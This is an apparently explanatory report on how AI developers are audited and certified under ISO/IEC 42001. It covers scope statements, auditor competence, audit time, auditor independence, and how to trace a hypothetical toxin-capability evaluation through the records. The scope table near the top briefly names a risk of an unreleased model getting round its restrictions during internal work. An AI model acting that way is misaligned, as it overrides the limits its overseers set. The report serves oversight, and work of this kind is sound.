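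| Public product | Monitoring for misuse, incident records, updates | A pattern in users' complaints |
| Internal use of unreleased models | Who may use a model, for what, and with access to which systems | A model that gets round its restrictions while doing internal work |
| Security of model weights | Access rights, logs and storage | A copy of the weights on a researcher's laptop |
| Cloud suppliers | Contracts, security conditions and the developer's reviews | Supplier staff who can reach the weights |

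Leaving one activity out of the scope can weaken the audit of another. Suppose the scope includes release decisions but not safety evaluation, perhaps because the testers belong to the research division and the release committee to the product division. The auditors can check that the committee received a test report before it voted, but not how the testers produced the report or whether an earlier draft was more alarming.

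A company can have good reasons for choosing a narrow scope. The buyer of a tool for sorting job applications mainly wants to know about that tool. Research teams change their methods often and may not yet have settled procedures to audit. A company can also start with one product, learn from the first audit and widen the scope later.

### The scopes that leading developers have published

The large cloud companies describe their ISO/IEC 42001 scopes by product. In November 2024, AWS announced certification for four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers; Q Business, an assistant for company staff; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. The certification body is Schellman Compliance, which ANAB accredits. AWS refers readers to the certificate for the current list of services. Auditors reported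 no findings at the first annual check in November 2025.

Google Cloud followed, announcing its certification on 18 December 2024 in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* (Manfra, 2024). Google Cloud's page *ISO/IEC 42001* now describes Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app as "certified", although the standard covers the management system behind them. The page doesn't name the certification body or mention Google DeepMind, the part of Google that develops the Gemini models. Readers can look up the certificate in IAF's public database, CertSearch.

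Microsoft has separate certificates for different products from the certification body Mastermind, which Microsoft says is accredited by the International Accreditation Service. One covers Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs, and its business chat. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*, Microsoft 365 Copilot was first certified in March 2025 and passed its 2026 audit without a nonconformity. Another certificate, announced on 17 July 2025, covers Security Copilot and Azure AI Foundry Models, a catalogue of models for software developers (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft makes more available than most, since its Service Trust Portal offers the audit report for Microsoft 365 as well as the certificate.

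Copilot also shows that a certificate scoped to a product may not cover the training of the model behind it. Copilot used OpenAI's models in 2025 and now also uses Anthropic's Claude, as Neowin reported. Auditors can examine how Microsoft selects and monitors these two suppliers. But OpenAI and Anthropic trained the models, so anyone who wants assurance about the training has to look at those companies' certificates.

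Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January 2025 that it had "achieved accredited certification" for its AI management system, again from Schellman. The announcement does not quote the scope, but it mentions policies for designing, developing and deploying AI systems, as well as testing and monitoring, which suggests that the scope extends beyond customer service and sales. Anthropic lists the certificate in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API (through which other companies' software uses its models), and sends users of its consumer plans to a different page. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), an entry in an industry register, gives a date but no scope. None of these pages shows whether auditors looked at training, the tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy or internal use of unreleased models. Readers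 could check the scope statement on the certificate, which Anthropic makes available through its Trust Center.

OpenAI's public pages give even less information on this point. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), updated on 28 July, shows which of its business products fall under ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy and SOC 2, an American type of auditor's report on controls. It has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* names four ISO standards in its introduction, all for security or privacy. OpenAI may have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but a customer could not learn its scope from these pages.

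IBM defined its scope as the Granite family of language models instead of a product. Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that Schellman found no nonconformities and that the process took less than three months. This scope is harder to separate from training than a product scope, because IBM makes the models itself, whereas a product can run on another company's models. It is unclear from the short description whether the scope includes versions that IBM never releases.

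A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), for the software company Automation Anywhere, gives more detail than the announcements of most of the larger companies. It covers Automation Anywhere's own models and the services from which it gets other developers' models. It also names the two clouds that host the products, the teams involved, including engineering, legal and procurement, and the site in San Jose. A list of verbs, from "designed" and "developed" to "supported", shows which stages of the work are in scope.

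### Whether ISO/IEC 42006 prevents a narrow scope

ISO/IEC 42006, the supplement for bodies that certify AI management systems, requires the certification body to ensure that the client's scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system", according to the text that NABCB reproduces. The statement of applicability, which lists the controls that the client applies or leaves out, must reflect this. The rule dates from 2025, after AWS and Google received their first certificates.

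The rule is useful once the client has named an AI system. A developer that certifies its own chatbot could hardly argue that training the underlying model, evaluating safety and deciding on release were not significant processes. A certification body that accepted "customer support for the chatbot" as the whole scope would be breaking the rule.

The wording is much less helpful for choosing which AI systems to include. It does not require a developer with three products and two unreleased models to include all five. If the certificate covers one chatbot, the certification body has to consider what is relevant to that chatbot. An unreleased model that only the company's researchers use is a different system, and its risks may be unrelated to the chatbot. The certification body must also judge what counts as "significant", and it is paid by the client.

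A developer might also try to treat its training division as an internal supplier. ISO/IEC 42006 partly covers this case. Where an activity is not entirely within the scope, the client's management system must deal with the interface to it, and the client must include it in the risk assessment. The standard's example is an AI system that runs on facilities shared with other organizations. This arrangement is sensible for a cloud supplier, but it would be a poor substitute for auditing the developer's own training division, because the auditors would see what the product team had written about the risks from training and little of the training itself. A strict certification body would refuse such a boundary under the rule on significant processes, but a lenient one could probably find a way to accept it.

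The rule prevents a developer from leaving out important stages of the work on a system it has chosen to certify, but the developer can still certify only its least worrying system.

### Why internal use belongs in the scope

This gap matters because the models a developer keeps to itself can be powerful and finished. A developer has each new model before its customers do, and if it judges a model too dangerous to sell, it can still let its own staff use it. A model can also be dangerous while it is still being developed. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level.

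A scope that lists public products works badly for an AI developer because it covers only the models the company considers safe enough to sell. If the company withholds a model because of a bad test result, the certificate doesn't cover that model.

Keeping a model internal removes some risks but leaves others. In the toxin case, cancelling the release would stop the public from asking the model for help. But the developer's staff could still ask it, and a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers also use their models to write software and run experiments. A model doing that work may have access to the company's code and computing clusters, and to the training of its successor, a level of access few customers would give it.

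The ISO/IEC 20000 model can cover internal use fairly easily. ISO/IEC 20000-1 applies to services for internal as well as external customers, so a research department that uses an unreleased model can count as the customer of the team that runs it. ISO/IEC 42001 is written for organizations that use AI as well as those that develop or provide it. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit programme to identify which of these roles the client has, and allows for more than one. A developer whose staff work with its own unreleased model is both producer and user, so an audit programme that listed it only as a provider of public products would be incomplete.

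### Rewriting a narrow scope statement

An invented company, Example AI Ltd, trains its own models and sells access to them. It might propose this scope, which is close in style to many real ones:

> The AI management system of Example AI Ltd supporting the provision of Example Assistant and the Example API to business customers.

With this wording, the certification body could insist on seeing how the company trained and tested the models behind the two products. It would have no clear basis for asking about a model that the company uses only internally, or about the free version of the assistant. A wider statement could read:

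> This scope covers the AI management system of Example AI Ltd for all general-purpose AI models that it trains, from collecting training data to deleting the model weights, whether or not it releases the models. It includes training, safety evaluation, decisions on internal use and release, use by the company's own staff and automated systems, and security of the weights. It also includes Example Assistant and the Example API for all customers, and control of suppliers of data, computing power and evaluations. The sites covered are London (research, evaluation and release decisions) and Dublin (product operations and incident response). The scope excludes AI software from other companies that staff use for office work.

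The words "all general-purpose AI models that it trains" bring each new model into the scope without a new certificate. The list includes a separate decision on internal use because staff may start working with a model months before anyone considers releasing it. "Automated systems" covers software that calls the model without a person typing the request. If the company trained its models through a subsidiary, the statement would have to name the subsidiary too; otherwise the certificate could fail to cover the training.

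The public statement of the wider scope does not name any unannounced models, which Example AI might object to revealing to outsiders. The auditors would need a list of these models, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 obliges certification bodies to keep it confidential. If the company refused to show the auditors records they needed, then under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification audit could not go ahead until they had access.

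Suppose Example AI gets the toxin result, cancels the release and lets 200 researchers keep using the model. Under the first statement, the auditors might never learn that the model exists. Under the second, they can ask who approved the internal use after the test result, which safeguards apply to the researchers, and who can copy the weights.

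## Choosing the auditors and calculating their time

Auditors who question Example AI Ltd about its unreleased model need the training to understand the answers and enough days to check them. Certification bodies follow written rules on training, audit time and independence. The independence rules still let the developer choose and pay its certification body.

### What auditors have to know

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires each certification body to set competence criteria for every "technical area" it works in. For service management, ISO/IEC defines the technical area as the service management system, its processes and the services in scope, excluding the underlying technology. An auditor of a database hosting company has to understand incident, change and supplier management but need not know how to run a database. This is reasonable, since ISO/IEC 20000-1 has the same requirements for every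 provider.

ISO/IEC 20000-6 requires auditors to have knowledge of the standard and its guidance, some awareness of the relevant law, and continuing training, but it sets no minimum years of experience. Certification bodies set their own minimums, as SRI, which is accredited by ANAB, does in its *ISO/IEC 20000-1 Information Technology Service Management System (ITSMS) Supplement* (2025).

ISO/IEC 42006 defines the technical area for AI much more broadly. According to the text that NABCB reproduces, it covers the field of AI (such as language processing or image recognition), the application (such as healthcare or fraud detection), or a combination of the two. A certification body that audits a maker of software for reading X-rays therefore has to decide what its team must know about images, healthcare, or both. The standard also sets minimum requirements for each auditor, close to those SRI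 sets for IT services.

| | AI management systems (ISO/IEC 42006) | Service management systems (SRI) |
|---|---|---|
| Education | University level, or equivalent training | Degree, or extensive experience and further training |
| Work experience | Four years in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems | Four years in IT, at least two of them in service management |
| Training | 24 hours, including AI management system audits | A recognized lead auditor course |
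| Earlier audits | Ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years | Four audits totalling at least 20 days |

An AI audit team must collectively know all the controls in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 and be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system. The second requirement is more useful for safety because it involves working backwards from a harm.

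A team leader needs experience from audits supervised by someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had probably met that condition when ISO published the rule in July 2025. ISO/IEC 42006 therefore accepts three information security audits in place of the three AI audits for up to two years after the year of publication, until the end of 2027. The year of work with AI systems is still required, but the leader of an AI audit in 2026 may have learned the job on information security audits, which check things like access rights and backup procedures.

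### Whether this is enough to judge dangerous-capability evaluations

Suppose the testers in the toxin test had instead reported that the new model gives beginners no real help. An auditor who meets the minimum requirements could check that the test plan existed before the test, that the testers followed it and that their report reached the release committee unchanged. Auditors with a background in information security routinely do this kind of work.

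It is harder to tell whether the reassuring result came from a harmless model or a weak test. The testers may have asked blunt questions and never tried to get round the model's refusals. They may have given the participants an afternoon for a task that needs a week. The marking scheme may have given no credit for partial help, even though partial help with the hardest step could matter most. Somebody who spent a year building fraud detection software could meet the minimum for an auditor but would have no particular reason to notice these problems.

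The broader definition of the technical area only partly helps. A certification body could accurately describe a developer's field as language processing and the application as a general-purpose assistant, and neither description would require the audit team to include anyone who knows biology or has run a capability test. The year of AI experience also need not be recent, although auditors must keep their knowledge current.

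A certification body can add technical experts to the team. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, mentions such experts helping to judge whether AI systems meet evaluation criteria. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an expert may advise the auditors but not act as an auditor, and an auditor must accompany the expert. A biologist could point out that a developer's test left out the most difficult step in making a toxin, but the auditor would have to record this against a specific requirement. If the criteria only require the developer to test before release, the auditor could not record the omission as a nonconformity.

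Experts may also be hard to find. ISO/IEC 42006 does not allow certification bodies to outsource the audit, so a certification body cannot hand the evaluation part to a specialist testing organization. It can contract individual employees of such an organization, because this is not outsourcing under ISO/IEC 17021-1. Those individuals must disclose any current or past relationship with the developer. Many of the best candidates have probably worked for a leading developer or been on a team that did.

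The minimum in ISO/IEC 42006 is enough for checking that a developer carried out its evaluations as planned, but not for judging whether the evaluations could have found the danger. For developers of the most capable models, a certification scheme should require at least one team member who has designed or run evaluations of the same kind. The requirement would have to be in writing, because a certification body that competes on price has little reason to add an expensive expert when its rivals don't.

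### How the number of audit days is calculated

For service management, the number of people in scope determines the starting figure for audit time. ISO/IEC counts them as full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees make one person, and gives the time for an initial audit in eight-hour days. For AI management systems, Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets the audit time. ISO lists the annex as normative, so certification bodies have to follow it. According to the contents list of the final draft (ISO, 2025), the count includes the people under the organization's control who take part in the AI life cycle.

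Sensiba, an audit firm, publishes figures for how many days an AI audit takes, which it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006. The figures depend on the client's role as well as its size. One role is AI producer, a client responsible for the whole cycle of designing, developing, testing and deploying AI products or services.

| People in scope | Service management (days) | AI producer, per Sensiba (days) | Several AI roles, per Sensiba (days) |
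|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 11–15 | 3.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 16–25 | 4.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| 26–45 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| 46–65 | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| 66–85 | 7 | 11 | 15 |
| 86–125 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
| 126–175 | 9 | 13 | 17.5 |
| 176–275 | 10 | not given | not given |
| 276–425 | 11 | not given | not given |
| 426–625 | 12 | not given | not given |
| 626–875 | 13 | not given | not given |
| 876–1,175 | 15 | not given | not given |

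The AI columns are based on one firm's description of the standard, so a developer should check them against Annex A before agreeing a budget. ISO sells the standard for 159 Swiss francs.

The audit times for service management include planning, reading documents and writing the report. At least 80% of that time must fall between the opening and closing meetings, when the auditors carry out the audit itself. For more than 1,175 people, the certification body calculates the time by extending the progression of the figures.

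Certification bodies can adjust the starting figure. For service management, they may cut it by up to 30%, for example if the client already holds another certificate, but never below 2.5 days. This minimum makes almost no difference, since a 30% cut to the smallest figure in the table gives 2.45 days.

The 30% limit on reductions matters more. European Accreditation's *Audit time determination to ISO/IEC 20000-6* (2024) answers a question about a calculation tool that produced the maximum cut in 95% of cases. In the example, the reductions added up to 70% and the increases to 10%, and the tool then trimmed the total to the permitted 30%. Whoever designed the tool evidently wanted to sell the shortest audit the rules allow. The association, whose members are European accreditation bodies, rejected the method on the grounds that reductions that systematically exceed the limit are not credible,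 whatever the formula.

NSAI, Ireland's standards body, also certifies companies and describes a similar procedure for AI audits. It starts from the number of staff involved in the AI life cycle, then applies percentage adjustments for regulated sectors, complex systems, sensitive or high-risk uses, and reliance on other companies.

### An audit of 150 people

Suppose Example AI has 150 people in scope. If it provided ordinary IT services, the starting figure would be 9 days. The largest permitted cut would leave 6.3 days, with about 5 of them for the audit itself. As an AI producer, its starting figure would be 13 days.

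Example AI's researchers also use its unreleased model, which gives it more than one role and raises the figure to 17.5 days. Sensiba adds that an organization can also base its estimate on "the higher-value role", which would bring Example AI back to 13. The estimate could therefore differ by four and a half days depending on whether the certification body counts internal use. The developer pays for each day, so it has a reason to describe itself simply as a producer.

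Even 17.5 days leave little time for each activity. If planning and writing take a fifth of the time, as in service management, the auditors have 14 days left. Divided among the eight activities that a developer could include in its scope, from data collection to cloud suppliers, that is less than two days each, and the auditors must also review internal audits and interview top management. In two days on safety evaluation, one auditor could read the plan for the toxin test, interview a few testers and follow a single result from the raw data to the release decision, but would not have time to repeat the test.

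Bringing in a biologist could reduce the auditors' time further. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not count technical experts' hours towards the required duration, but ISO/IEC 42006 describes the times in Annex A as covering the audit team "and potential technical experts on site". A certification body could read this as allowing two days of the biologist's time to replace two days of an auditor's. A scheme for AI developers should specify that experts' time is additional to the required audit time.

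ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certification body to schedule extra time, where needed, to evaluate the corrective action for each nonconformity. An auditor who finds many problems should therefore not have to skip part of the audit to deal with them.

Headcount is a poor guide to the risks of AI, though it is a fair starting point for IT services, where more staff usually means more services, shifts and sites. A laboratory of 20 people that trains a powerful model on rented computers would start at 9.5 days if it had several roles, while a company of 170 that adapts other developers' models for online shops could start at 17.5. If a developer hands work to its own AI systems, the headcount does not include them. The percentages that NSAI describes for complexity and high-risk uses can correct some of this, but they apply to a small number of days.

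The method also gives developers an incentive to narrow the scope, because leaving out the training division removes its staff from the count and makes the audit shorter and cheaper. Sensiba advises clients to include contractors and support teams such as IT and security where their work affects the AI management system. A certification body should check the headcount against the organization chart, because the client supplies the figure.

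### Rules on consultancy and internal audits

ISO/IEC 17021-1 bans certification bodies from offering management system consultancy, since they could be auditing their own advice. It also bans them from carrying out internal audits for the clients they certify. If a certification body has done internal audits for an organization, the recognized remedy is to wait at least two years after the last one before certifying it. The same gap applies when the client took advice from a company connected with the certification body, and it applies to individuals too. For example, someone who helped Example AI write its testing procedures until March 2026 should stay off the audit until March 2028.

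For AI, ISO/IEC 42006 extends the ban on consultancy to information security, data protection and risk management. For example, a certification body may not act as an AI client's external data protection officer. It also may not recommend specific solutions or perform internal audits for a client, even if it calls them inspections or assessments. It may still teach public courses that contain only general information, and it may check whether a client is ready for the audit, as long as the check contains no advice and does not shorten the audit.

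The rules are less clear about a certification body that also tests models for a fee. Running a capability test and reporting the score does not clearly count as management system consultancy. But if the same organization later audits how the developer chose and interpreted its tests, it will be examining a process it took part in. A strict reading of the impartiality rules would keep the two jobs separate, and an AI safety scheme should state this explicitly.

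ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certification bodies to have insurance, or an alternative to it, for injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to their clients' annual revenue. The requirement concerns breaches of organizational duties connected with ISO/IEC 42001 and does not make the certification body liable for the client's products. For a developer with revenue in the billions, the required coverage could be large enough to exclude small certification bodies.

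The client still chooses and pays the certification body under these rules. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the body to evaluate its sources of income and demonstrate that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. The client also receives the auditors' names in advance and can object to any of them, and the body must change the team if the objection is valid.

### What happens when the audited company pays

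The best evidence on choosing auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment with 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half of the plants, assigned auditors to them at random, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the measurements at some of these plants. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

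Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. Under the new one, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. This reduction matters most for safety, since more honest reports would be of little use if the plants changed nothing.

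The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. The repeat visits alone may have led some auditors to report honestly. Pollution is also easier to check than a management system. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a week later, but no instrument can measure whether a risk committee took a warning seriously. If anything, this makes the result more worrying for management system audits, because Gujarat's auditors misreported numbers that someone else could measure, and a judgement that a procedure is "adequate" is much harder to prove wrong.

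In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers to international brands. Auditors found fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also found fewer when the team had visited that supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when all of them were men.

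This was not an experiment, so suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the others, and some may really have fewer violations. Such differences are less likely to explain the results on training and experience, unless buyers send their best auditors to the worst factories. The finding on repeat visits may reflect factories fixing what the team found the first time. Still, the pattern on payment agrees with the result from Gujarat, where assignment was random.

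Neither study covered certification under ISO/IEC 17021-1. Together they make it reasonable to expect some leniency when a developer pays for the audit, but they don't show how much.

### The case for client-paid audits and the alternatives

Letting the developer choose and pay its auditor has practical advantages. The developer benefits from the certificate, and in a voluntary scheme nobody else has an obvious reason to pay. It must also show the auditor confidential files on unreleased models, and will probably do so more willingly if it has chosen the firm.

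Certification bodies can also point to their accreditation. ANAB visits SRI's offices at least once a year and watches SRI's auditors conduct at least one ISO/IEC 20000-1 audit. A certification body would be foolish to overlook problems for one client's fee, because losing its accreditation would put its business with every client at risk.

This argument is convincing where a certification body has hundreds of small clients and bad audits come to light. It is less convincing for leading AI developers, because there are only a few of them and having one as a client helps to attract others. Audit reports are also confidential. If a lax audit missed a weakness in the toxin testing, the weakness might not cause harm for years, and it might be impossible to trace the harm to the audit. An accreditation body that watches one audit a year will rarely see one at a leading developer.

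Large customers could pay for the audit instead. Several banks that buy access to the same model could commission a joint audit, and the supplier study suggests it would be stricter. But banks would mainly ask about data protection and reliability, and they have little more interest than the developer in whether the model helps strangers make a toxin.

A regulator could collect fixed fees from developers and randomly assign the auditors, much as in Gujarat. This option has the strongest evidence. It would need legal force, since in a voluntary market a developer could go to a scheme that let it choose its auditor. It would also need enough qualified certification bodies for random assignment to be useful. If only three have people who understand capability evaluations, and one of them has advised the developer, only two are eligible.

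Repeat checks would be easier to introduce. The owner of a certification scheme could have a second team re-examine a random sample of audits, using the same records, and publish how often the teams disagreed. Developers could still choose their certification bodies. The scheme could also require a new team leader every three years, in line with the finding on repeat visits. A newcomer with less than two days per activity will spend part of that time learning how the developer works, so it would be sensible to keep one experienced member when replacing the leader.

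### Accredited and unaccredited certificates

The rules on competence, time and independence apply only to certification bodies that want accreditation. A firm without accreditation can send anyone for half a day and still issue an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. When ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025, BSI's global digital director, Mark Thirwell, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers of AI audits. The warning is fair, though BSI sells certification itself and would gain if customers avoided such providers.

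BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* describes compliance with the standard as necessary for certification bodies in this market. In practice, accreditation bodies impose this requirement, so it doesn't bind firms that never apply for accreditation. Europe may soon adopt the same rules as its own standard. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project to do this, begun on 26 May 2026.

Accredited certification bodies for ISO/IEC 42001 include Schellman, which certified AWS, Anthropic and IBM, and Mastermind, Microsoft's certification body. Schellman describes itself as the first that ANAB accredited for the standard. There are certainly others, but a full count would require adding up the registers of the national accreditation bodies and would soon be out of date.

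A reader can check a certificate by looking up the certification body in the accreditation body's register. The entry has to mention ISO/IEC 42001, because accreditation is granted separately for each standard, and a firm with a long record in ISO 9001 may have none for AI. Anyone can also ask the certification body whether a certificate is valid and what it covers. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires accredited bodies to answer, with rare exceptions for reasons such as security. Readers can also search IAF's CertSearch database.

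A certificate's appearance is a weaker guide. Accredited certifiers usually print the accreditation body's symbol on their certificates, though ISO/IEC 17021-1 allows this without requiring it. SRI promises to make any unaccredited statements clearly distinguishable from its accredited certificates, but a firm without accreditation has made no such promise and can easily copy a symbol. A certifier can also invent its own accreditor, so if the certificate names an unfamiliar one, it is worth checking whether that body belongs to IAF or one of the regional associations.

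## Carrying out the audit and deciding on certification

Once the certification body has settled the scope, the team and the number of days, it audits the client in two stages. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the same order for an IT provider and an AI developer. In stage 1, the auditors examine how the client has designed its management system and whether it is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they check whether staff follow the system in practice. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to issue the certificate.

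### Stage 1: design and readiness

In stage 1, the auditors mostly read and plan. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a set of slides from an American accreditation body, they review the client's documents and gather information about its sites, its processes and the laws that apply to it. They assess how well the client understands the standard, and whether it is planning and performing internal audits and management reviews. They also decide what to focus on in stage 2.

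ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. In the text that NABCB reproduces, auditors must understand the design of the AI management system in light of the client's risk assessment and policies, and write a stage 1 report that the certification body reviews before deciding to proceed. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a note for the certification body's clients, describes a visit that usually lasts two days and includes a meeting with top management and a review of the statement of applicability.

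Stage 1 is the best time to deal with vague commitments, such as "appropriate monitoring" of each model. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes independent reviews of whether developers follow their frameworks, and suggests breaking each commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. Its example controls for keeping a model's safety case accurate after release include two named monitors and a quarterly review of the threats. Such a list makes the audit possible, although a developer could have both monitors in place and still miss a problem.

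The auditors tell the client which concerns could become nonconformities in stage 2, and the client gets time to resolve them. Stage 2 may be postponed or cancelled because of these concerns. If the management system changes significantly between the two stages, as it clearly would if a developer replaced its safety framework, the certification body must consider repeating all or part of stage 1.

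### Stage 2: the system in operation

In stage 2, the auditors visit the client's sites and look for evidence that the management system works. The topics IAS lists include control of operations, performance against the client's own targets, internal audits, and management's responsibility for its policies. For AI developers, ISO/IEC 42006 adds the objective of confirming that the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures.

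The auditors interview people, observe work and read records. Each method makes up for weaknesses in the others. Meeting records may show that the release committee discussed a test result for 40 minutes, but a committee member may mention in an interview that the chief executive had already announced the release date. If an engineer says that the company's software blocks any model version without an approval, the auditor can ask to watch the engineer try to deploy one in a test environment.

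ISO (2025), a draft new edition of the general guidance on auditing management systems, advises auditors to accept information as evidence only if they can verify it at least in part. After hearing about the announced release date, the auditor would therefore look for the announcement.

Interviews work only if staff feel free to talk. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, have a financial interest in the release or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. The presence of a guide from the client can make this worse. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a guide accompanies each auditor unless the team leader and the client agree otherwise, and may witness the audit on the client's behalf. Guides must not influence the audit, but a junior tester will probably say less about a rushed evaluation if the guide is the head of the product division. At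 an AI developer, the team leader should ask to interview testers without a guide.

### Following one change and one model release

An auditor following an audit trail traces a single piece of work through every step and compares the records with one another. Two hypothetical cases show how far this method, used for IT services, also applies to AI.

Example Payroll Ltd calculates wages for other companies and wants to upgrade its database. An engineer requests the change on 2 March, and the change manager and a customer representative approve it on 5 March. On 9 March, staff recalculate 500 old payslips on a copy of the new database and practise switching back to the old one. They release the upgrade on 14 March and review it two weeks later.

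Example AI Ltd is preparing a new model. Its staff assess the risks on 2 March and set a limit: the model must not give beginners meaningful help in making a toxin. The testers finish their evaluation on 20 March and report no significant effect. On 25 March, a committee decides that the model's trained refusals and a filter for dangerous requests are sufficient safeguards. The head of research signs the release on 30 March, and monitoring starts the next day.

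| Step in the IT change, and evidence of conformity | Step in the model release, and evidence of conformity | What the auditor must judge about the release |
|---|---|---|
| Request: a dated record of the reason, the services affected and the risks | Risk assessment: a dated record of the risks considered and the limit, approved before the test results came in | Whether staff considered realistic misuse, such as a user who combines the model with web searches |
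| Approval: a decision before the release by people with the authority to make it | Evaluation results: a test plan that predates the test, the raw scores and the version tested | Whether the test could have revealed the danger |
| Test: results for the 500 payslips, a plan for switching back and proof that it works | Safeguard decision: minutes, test results for the filter and reasons for accepting the remaining risk | Whether the people who attacked the filter had enough skill and time |
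| Release: a deployment log that matches the approved version and date | Sign-off: a signature from an authorized manager for the version tested, against the original limit | Whether the manager saw the unfavourable results as well as the summary |
| Review: notes on incidents since the release and any follow-up | Monitoring: alerts, the staff's responses and a rule for when to restrict the model | Whether the monitoring would notice a patient user who spreads a request over many conversations |

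The records in the two trails are similar. If Example AI tested version 7.1 and released version 7.3 after more training, an auditor could see from the version numbers that the released version was not the one tested.

The IT auditor also has to judge whether a test was adequate, since 500 payslips might not include anyone on parental leave. But if the test was too weak, employees will notice the errors on payday, and their complaints will appear in the incident records before the next audit. A weak toxin test, however, may have no visible consequence for years. Example AI's incident log could be empty because the model is harmless, because nobody dangerous has used it yet or because the monitoring doesn't work.

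Both trails start with the client's own paperwork, so the auditor can't use them to find work that has none, such as a database upgrade that an engineer made without filing a request. The auditor should also work backwards, starting from the deployment logs and looking for the matching approvals. At an AI developer, this means taking the list of models running on its computers, including those that only staff use, and asking for the risk assessment of each one.

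### Whether the evaluation was good enough

Suppose the auditor asks for the raw scores behind Example AI's reassuring report. The testers gave 30 beginners a harmless task that requires much the same skills as making the toxin. Seven of the 15 who could use the model succeeded, compared with three of the 15 who had only an ordinary search engine. The report correctly states that the difference is not statistically significant. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 12% of the time, and researchers usually call a result significant only if that figure is 5% or less.

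The committee read this as "no meaningful help". Although the company had followed its procedure at every step, the test was too small to support that conclusion. The result is also compatible with a model that more than doubles a beginner's chance of success. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, the testers would have needed roughly 50 people in each group.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance reviews, which examine whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and its use are enough for the risk. A certification audit falls between the two. ISO/IEC 42006 requires auditors to determine whether the AI management system is effective, so they must do more than confirm that a test took place. But the standard doesn't give them criteria for a good capability test.

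ISO's draft guidance encourages auditors to go further. It notes that some clauses are not easily checked against a written procedure, and advises auditors to use professional judgement on whether the client has met the intent, without focusing on individual clauses at the expense of the intended outcome. This is only guidance, but an auditor of Example AI could also rely on ISO/IEC 42001, which requires risk assessments to be valid. It is hard to call an assessment valid if it treats an inconclusive test as proof of safety.

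If auditors judge the science, two audit teams could disagree about the same test, and a developer could fail because its auditor misunderstood the subject. Auditors can reduce this risk by recording a nonconformity only where the developer's own evidence contradicts or fails to support its conclusion, as it does here. They would leave unresolved scientific questions, such as whether the harmless task was a good substitute for the real one, to people who run such tests.

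Auditors without a background in biology can still ask what result would have stopped the release, and whether anyone wrote it down before the test. They can also ask whether the test has ever produced a worrying result, for example with a model whose safeguards the testers had removed. If it never has, the auditor has no evidence that the test can detect a dangerous model.

### What a sample can miss

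ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the final version of the new edition, states that audit evidence generally comes from samples because time and resources are limited.

Suppose Example Payroll made 200 changes in a year, and staff released ten of them without approval. An auditor who picks ten changes at random has a 95% chance of drawing a regular one first, because 190 of the 200 are regular. The chance is slightly lower for each further draw, since one regular change has already gone:

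190/200 × 189/199 × … × 181/191 ≈ 0.59

The auditor therefore misses all ten irregular changes about 59% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would have to sample 51 changes.

Auditors can improve their chances of finding irregular changes by choosing where to look. Suppose 20 of the 200 changes were emergencies and eight of the ten irregular changes were among them, which is plausible because people skip steps when they are in a hurry. If the auditor picks all ten records at random from the emergencies, the chance of missing every irregular one falls to about 1 in 2,800. But if the irregular changes were all routine ones, the auditor would miss them all. The ISO draft accepts this kind of judgement-based sampling but notes that nobody can calculate how uncertain the conclusion is.

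An AI developer has far fewer releases. If one of 12 model releases in a year was irregular, a random sample of three would miss it 75% of the time, since nine of the 12 would be left out. Auditors have little excuse for sampling so few releases, because at an hour per file they could check the dates, versions and signatures of all 12 in a day and a half.

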